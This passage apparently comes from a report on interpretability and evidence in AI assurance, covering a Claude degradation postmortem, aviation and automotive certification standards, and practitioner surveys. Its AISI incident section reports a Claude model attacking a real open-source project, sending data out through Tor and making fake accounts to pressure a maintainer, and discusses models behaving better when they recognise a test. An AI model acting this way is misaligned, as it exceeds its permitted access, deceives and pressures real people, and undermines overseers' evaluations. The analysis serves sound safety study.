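This changes the prediction in the intended direction, but Caruana and colleagues did not show that it would save lives. The hospital records cannot be used to test this, because patients with asthma did better in them, so a corrected model would look less accurate. A direct test would require withholding intensive care from some of these patients, which would be unethical. The case therefore supports using readable models to find faults before deployment, but it provides no failure rate and no measurement of the repair's benefit.

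### Degraded answers from Claude

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. The company's account, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), traced the problem to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models:

- A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour.
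- A wrong setting on some servers occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers.
- A compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip, had a hidden bug. It could cause the software to select the wrong candidates for the next token.

Anthropic's routine evaluations had not revealed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Small effects are also hard to see in an average. If 0.8 per cent of requests had gone to the wrong servers and all of those requests had failed, a benchmark score would have fallen by less than one percentage point. That is smaller than the standard error on a test of 500 tasks with a success rate of 80 per cent, which is 1.8 points.

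Engineers found the causes by comparing user reports with recent changes, examining the servers and reproducing faults in isolation. For the compiler bug, they wrote a short program that gave wrong results on the affected chips and correct ones on an ordinary processor. They needed detailed access to the system's code but did not need to interpret what the network had learned. With the compiler bug, the software would have chosen a bad token even if the network had calculated the right probabilities, so studying the network's features would not have revealed the cause.

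Anthropic corrected the routing, reversed the faulty setting and replaced the approximate method of selecting tokens with an exact one. The engineers reproduced the compiler bug, which is strong evidence that they had found a real cause. The evidence that the fixes restored answer quality is less complete, because the account does not compare failure rates before and after. Anthropic also reversed the token-selection change on Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers could not reproduce the bug there.

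### An AI agent that attacked a real project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. On 28 July 2026, its security monitoring detected data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Within minutes, staff began reviewing the agent's activity. They found that it had proposed a malicious change to the code of a real open-source project, and they stopped all related evaluations.

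The agent was Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which was trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, reports 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges. Unlike most investigations, this one has a measure of exposure (the number of attempts), which gives a rate of about 16 such actions per 100 attempts. This rate applies only to those challenges, with internet access on and the model's usual cyber safeguards off, so it does not estimate how often the public version would take such actions.

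The paper left uncertain how far the model had recognised that its targets were real people. In October, AISI examined this in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* by replaying the scenario with some facts changed. Telling the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. When the researchers asked the model separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful.

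The replay required no access to the model's internals, and Karvonen and colleagues used the same method to explain unexpected behaviour. The result is good evidence against the most reassuring explanation, that the model attacked only because nobody had told it the target was real. It does not establish what caused the attacks. The model may not have believed the added statement, or it may have understood the harm and given more weight to solving the challenge. Evidence from inside the model might help distinguish these possibilities, but it would need testing against further replays.

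In its own assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, published in October, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". For instance, the model had made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. People can make this judgement from the record of the model's actions without knowing the mechanism behind them.

Searching such records can also reveal how widespread a problem is. In a separate inquiry into four other incidents, Anthropic scanned transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but finding four known incidents is weak evidence that the search was thorough. If the four were typical and independent, a method that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6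 per cent of the time. The number of transcripts is also a poor measure of exposure, because a model can attack a real target only in runs where it has internet access.

It is also unclear whether newer models have overcome the problem. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have become less willing to attack, or behaved better because they recognised the test. Comparing only the runs in which a model did not mention a test would help, but a model can suspect one without writing it down. Researchers could look for internal activity associated with that suspicion, suppress it and count the attacks again. If the rate stayed low, that would be better evidence of a real improvement, provided they had also shown that the suppression worked and did not otherwise change the model's behaviour.

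## Standards, certification documents and practitioner surveys

Regulators usually have to approve a new aircraft or train before it has a record of crashes and miles like that of a driverless fleet. Standards set out the evidence that developers must provide at that stage. Committees of engineers, manufacturers and regulators write them, so the standards are good evidence of what experienced people consider necessary. But neither standards nor practitioner surveys can show that following a requirement lowers the failure rate.

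### Tracing requirements to code

In conventional certification, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and they trace each piece of code back to a requirement. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, relies on this practice. Suppose an aircraft must warn its pilots if it descends below 1,000 feet with the landing gear up. A programmer writes a few lines that compare the altitude with the threshold, and a tester runs them at 990 and 1,010 feet, with the gear up and down. If reviewers then find code that has no requirement or that no test runs, either the requirements or tests are incomplete, or the code should not be there.

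A neural network that recognises runways in camera images runs code that multiplies and adds numbers, and the same code could run a network that recognises cats. The weights make the network a runway detector, and nobody wrote them to meet a requirement. Checking that tests have run every line also helps little, because a single image runs almost all of the code.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains the broken chain partly by quoting a report for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". Developers can show that training usually produces the required behaviour, but they cannot point to the part of the design that guarantees it. The paper also cites DO-178C's assumption that the same input always produces the same output, which is a weaker explanation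 because a network with fixed weights can be as repeatable as any other program.

Interpretability might restore some of the traceability chain, for instance by identifying the part of the network that detects runway edges. But tracing a requirement is much harder than explaining one output. A heat map may show that the network used the runway's edges in one image, whereas a certifier needs to know that it will use them in every condition the requirement covers.

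### Failure-rate targets

Aviation authorities set stricter limits for failures with worse consequences. The guidance to EASA's certification specifications for large aeroplanes gives these limits as average probabilities per flight hour. The last column shows the level of rigour engineers normally apply when developing a part whose failure would have that effect.

| Worst effect of the failure | Limit per flight hour | Development level |
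|---|---|---|
| Minor: slightly lower safety margins | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major: significantly lower safety margins | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level has one failure limit for systems that act only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for those that act often or continuously. The table adds the amount of failure-free testing needed to demonstrate each limit at 95 per cent confidence, calculated from the 3/n bound.

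| Level | Limit per demand | Clean demands needed | Limit per hour | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

Testing could therefore support even the strictest level for a shutdown system, if engineers can produce 30,000 realistic emergencies. For continuous operation, testing is impractical at the higher levels. Aviation certification and IEC 61508 therefore call for more rigorous software development at higher levels, instead of a measured software failure rate. When a learned component cannot be traced from requirement to code, this weakens the evidence meant to make up for the limits of testing.

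Some targets are relative rather than absolute. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), the DEEL project's white paper, describes a European railway rule that accepts a new system if it adds no risk compared with a similar existing one. For cars, a standard on the safety of intended functions gives the example of an automatic emergency brake. Engineers estimate from field data how often rear-end collisions happen without the brake, then calculate how many kilometres of driving data they need to show that the brake's own hazardous errors are rarer.

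### The DEEL white paper

Delseny and colleagues came from companies and public bodies including Airbus, Thales, Renault and the French railway SNCF. They considered only systems that learn from labelled examples and finish learning before they enter service, and asked what properties such a system would need for certification. Explainability was one of the eight properties they listed; others included robustness, data quality and verifiability.

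They first tried to trace each possible mistake in development, such as a poor choice of starting weights, to its effect on safety. Training was too opaque and complex for this, so they instead studied how design choices affect the eight properties. This made the analysis manageable but left open how much each property contributes to safety.

Delseny and colleagues also looked for opaque components that authorities already accept. Complex commercial processors are partly black boxes, and certifiers rely on evidence such as long service, widespread use and a falling rate of newly discovered defects. This is a good precedent for trusting a component's behaviour without fully understanding it. But a processor has a precisely defined set of instructions and runs in millions of devices, while a learned component may do one specialised job in a few aircraft. They conclude that the processor rules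 would be hard to apply to learned components.

A more promising example was a small network that advises drones on how to avoid collisions. It needed 3 megabytes of memory, compared with 2 gigabytes for the lookup tables it could replace. Researchers proved mathematically that it had certain safety properties, such as giving no unnecessary advice to turn. The proofs used the network's weights but did not require anyone to understand what its parts represent.

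On explainability, Delseny and colleagues argue that the need depends on who is in control:

- With full autonomy, the system needs strong guarantees before anyone deploys it. Explanation becomes useful after an accident, when investigators must find the cause and work out which other situations could trigger the same failure.
- When a system can hand control to an operator, the operator has to know why it is doing so, what its limits are and what actions are possible. Studying the network's internal logic could waste time that the operator needs to react.
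- Under supervised use, an expert reviews the system's decisions. A doctor needs reasons to choose among possible diagnoses, while a driver needs to see at once which object the car is reacting to.

This division is useful because some of these people would get the wrong information under a single requirement for "explainability". However, Delseny and colleagues based it on engineering judgement and did not test operators. Later trials with operators have shown that even experts may accept wrong outputs when they see explanations.

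Explanations could also give a certifying authority confidence in a design, but Delseny and colleagues warned that no concrete methods existed for proving an explanation correct. They listed "To what extent explainability is needed for certification?" as an open challenge.

### What current documents ask for

EASA has published the most detailed guidance on explanations. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, sets nine objectives for explanations to engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, and gives separate guidance on explanations for pilots and other users. EASA asks developers to identify who needs explanations, describe what each group needs, and document methods that meet those needs. At a minimum, the explanations should help clarify how inputs relate to outputs, detect remaining bias and show that there is no unintended behaviour.

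The other six objectives concern confidence estimates, monitoring and data recording. For example, the system should check that its inputs stay within the conditions it was designed for and record enough data for investigators to reconstruct an accident. These are sensible ways to improve reliability, but a developer could meet most of them without tracing a decision through the network.

EASA treats confidence in the system's performance as a prerequisite for explanation, so an explanation cannot make up for poor test results. It leaves the choice of explanation method open and gives heat maps as one example. Adebayo and colleagues' experiments with X-rays showed that heat maps are weak evidence that a system has no unintended behaviour. EASA expects research to produce better techniques.

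In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) says the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. It also suggests that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. This resembles Scorzato's exemption for networks whose suggestions are checked separately.

EASA is now turning the guidance into rules. Its first proposal, from November 2025, responds to the EU's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists explainability among the framework's key elements. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

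*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft aviation industry standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". It outlines requirements for performance, data quality and the development process, with no separate objective for explanation. The standard's first edition covers only supervised learning that stops before deployment, and excludes parts that need development level A or B. It also excludes human factors, which EUROCAE is covering in a separate report now in preparation.

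The restriction to level C is easier to justify than a general requirement for explanation, because it directly limits the harm a learned component can do. It also keeps the required failure rate closer to what testing can demonstrate. A hundred test systems could complete 300,000 hours in about four months, enough to support the level C limit of one failure in 100,000 hours. The same systems would need about 34 years to support the level B limit.

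ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, covers the safety of AI in production cars. The August 2024 draft has a clause on assurance arguments. It lists heat maps and interpretable features among possible measures in an annex that is for information only. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), or TR 5469, is a technical report on functional safety that discusses explainability but sets no requirements. It notes that some international standards forbid AI in safety functions altogether. In May 2024, ISO and IEC registered a successor that will contain requirements.

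The technical report also argues that engineers can check a learned model against existing science if that science explains how the inputs determine the right output. Where no such theory exists, safety is much harder to demonstrate. This argument supports using known physics as evidence, but it does not show that examining the network's internals can replace that knowledge.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. It lists "explainable and interpretable" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and treats another, "valid and reliable", as a foundation for the rest. It recommends that organisations explain and validate their models but does not prescribe a method.

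Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding, requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover matters such as accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, include information that helps explain the output. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and does not mention explanation. Neither article sets a maximum failure rate or requires anyone to trace a network's computations.

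These articles do not apply directly to aircraft and cars, which have their own safety laws, but lawmakers must take them into account when writing new rules for those sectors. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them, as Evans, Nance and colleagues (2025) describe in *Explain Yourself*. That right helps people contest a decision, and any effect on reliability would be indirect.

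The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the type of system. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* proposed postponing the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

| Document | Status | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | Guidance from March 2024; EASA took comments on a third issue until August 2026 | An objective, with a choice of methods |
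| EASA rules | Proposal from November 2025 | Part of the proposed framework |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft; EUROCAE aims to publish by 31 December 2026 | No objective in the 2025 presentation |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published December 2024; ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 | Optional |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Report from January 2024 | Discussed, with no requirement |
| NIST framework | Voluntary, from January 2023 | Recommended |
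| AI Act, Article 13 | Law in force since August 2024, with later application dates | Users must be able to interpret outputs |
| AI Act, Article 15 | As for Article 13 | Absent |

### Where interpretability fits in an assurance case

An assurance case sets out claims about a system, the evidence for them, and the arguments that connect the two. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence for AI systems into seven families. One is mechanistic evidence, and the others include test results, formal proofs and field data.

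Suppose a carmaker wants to sell its pedestrian detector in a region where 5 per cent of encounters with pedestrians happen on roads without painted markings. It claims that the detector will miss at most one pedestrian in 5,000 there. All its test images so far come from marked roads. The case might contain these supporting claims:

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The detector rarely misses people on marked roads | 30,000 representative encounters without a miss |
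| It rarely misses people on unmarked roads | 3,000 representative encounters without a miss |
| The tests include every important condition that affects its success | Experts' list of hazards, experiments with edited images, interpretability findings |
| The detector on sale is the one that engineers tested | Version records |

Interpretability evidence enters in the third row. Before the second set of tests, a tool suggests that the detector relies on painted stripes. Without data from unmarked roads, an assessor cannot rule out that it misses everyone there, which would mean one miss in about 20 encounters overall. The engineers therefore run the 3,000 extra tests. If all succeed, the upper bound becomes

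0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.000145, or about one miss in 6,900.

This supports the carmaker's claim, with at least 90 per cent confidence that both bounds hold. The tool helped by showing which tests were missing, but the failure rate came from the tests. An expert who knew the region might have asked for the same tests without the tool.

A stronger use of an interpretability tool would be to argue that the tests are complete because the tool found no other suspicious cues. That argument needs evidence of how often the tool misses such cues. *Explainable AI* (2026) compares explanation methods to structural inspection. Engineers who inspect aircraft for cracks measure how reliably their instruments detect cracks of different sizes, and an assessor would need similar figures for an interpretability tool.

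The case also depends on the detector staying the same, which not every developer can ensure. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out that many applications use language models that another company maintains and may change without notice.

### What practitioners report

*Measuring Agents in Production* (December 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and examined 20 cases in depth. Reliability was the greatest challenge in developing agents, mainly because developers found it hard to ensure and check that agents were correct. Developers responded with simple controls. Some 68 per cent of the agents in use took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74 per cent depended mainly on people to evaluate them.

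LangChain, a company that sells tools for building agents, surveyed more than 1,300 professionals in late 2025 for its *State of Agent Engineering*. About a third named quality as a main barrier to deploying agents. About 89 per cent had tools for observing their agents, while 52 per cent ran evaluations on test sets. The observation tools usually log an agent's steps and its use of other software. These logs can help an engineer find the step that went wrong, but they do not show what inside the model caused the error. LangChain's customers may be more likely than other developers to answer its survey and to use such tools.

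People who use AI tools have similar worries. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of more than 49,000 software developers, 46 per cent distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33 per cent trusted it. The most common frustration, which 66 per cent reported, was answers that were almost right.

The main results of these surveys do not show how many developers use interpretability tools such as probes or sparse autoencoders. Low use would be weak evidence that the tools are unhelpful, because many developers cannot try them. In the December 2025 study, 70 per cent relied on prompting existing models without changing their weights. Developers who use a model over the internet usually cannot read its internal activity, so any benefit from white-box methods would have to come from the company that runs the model.
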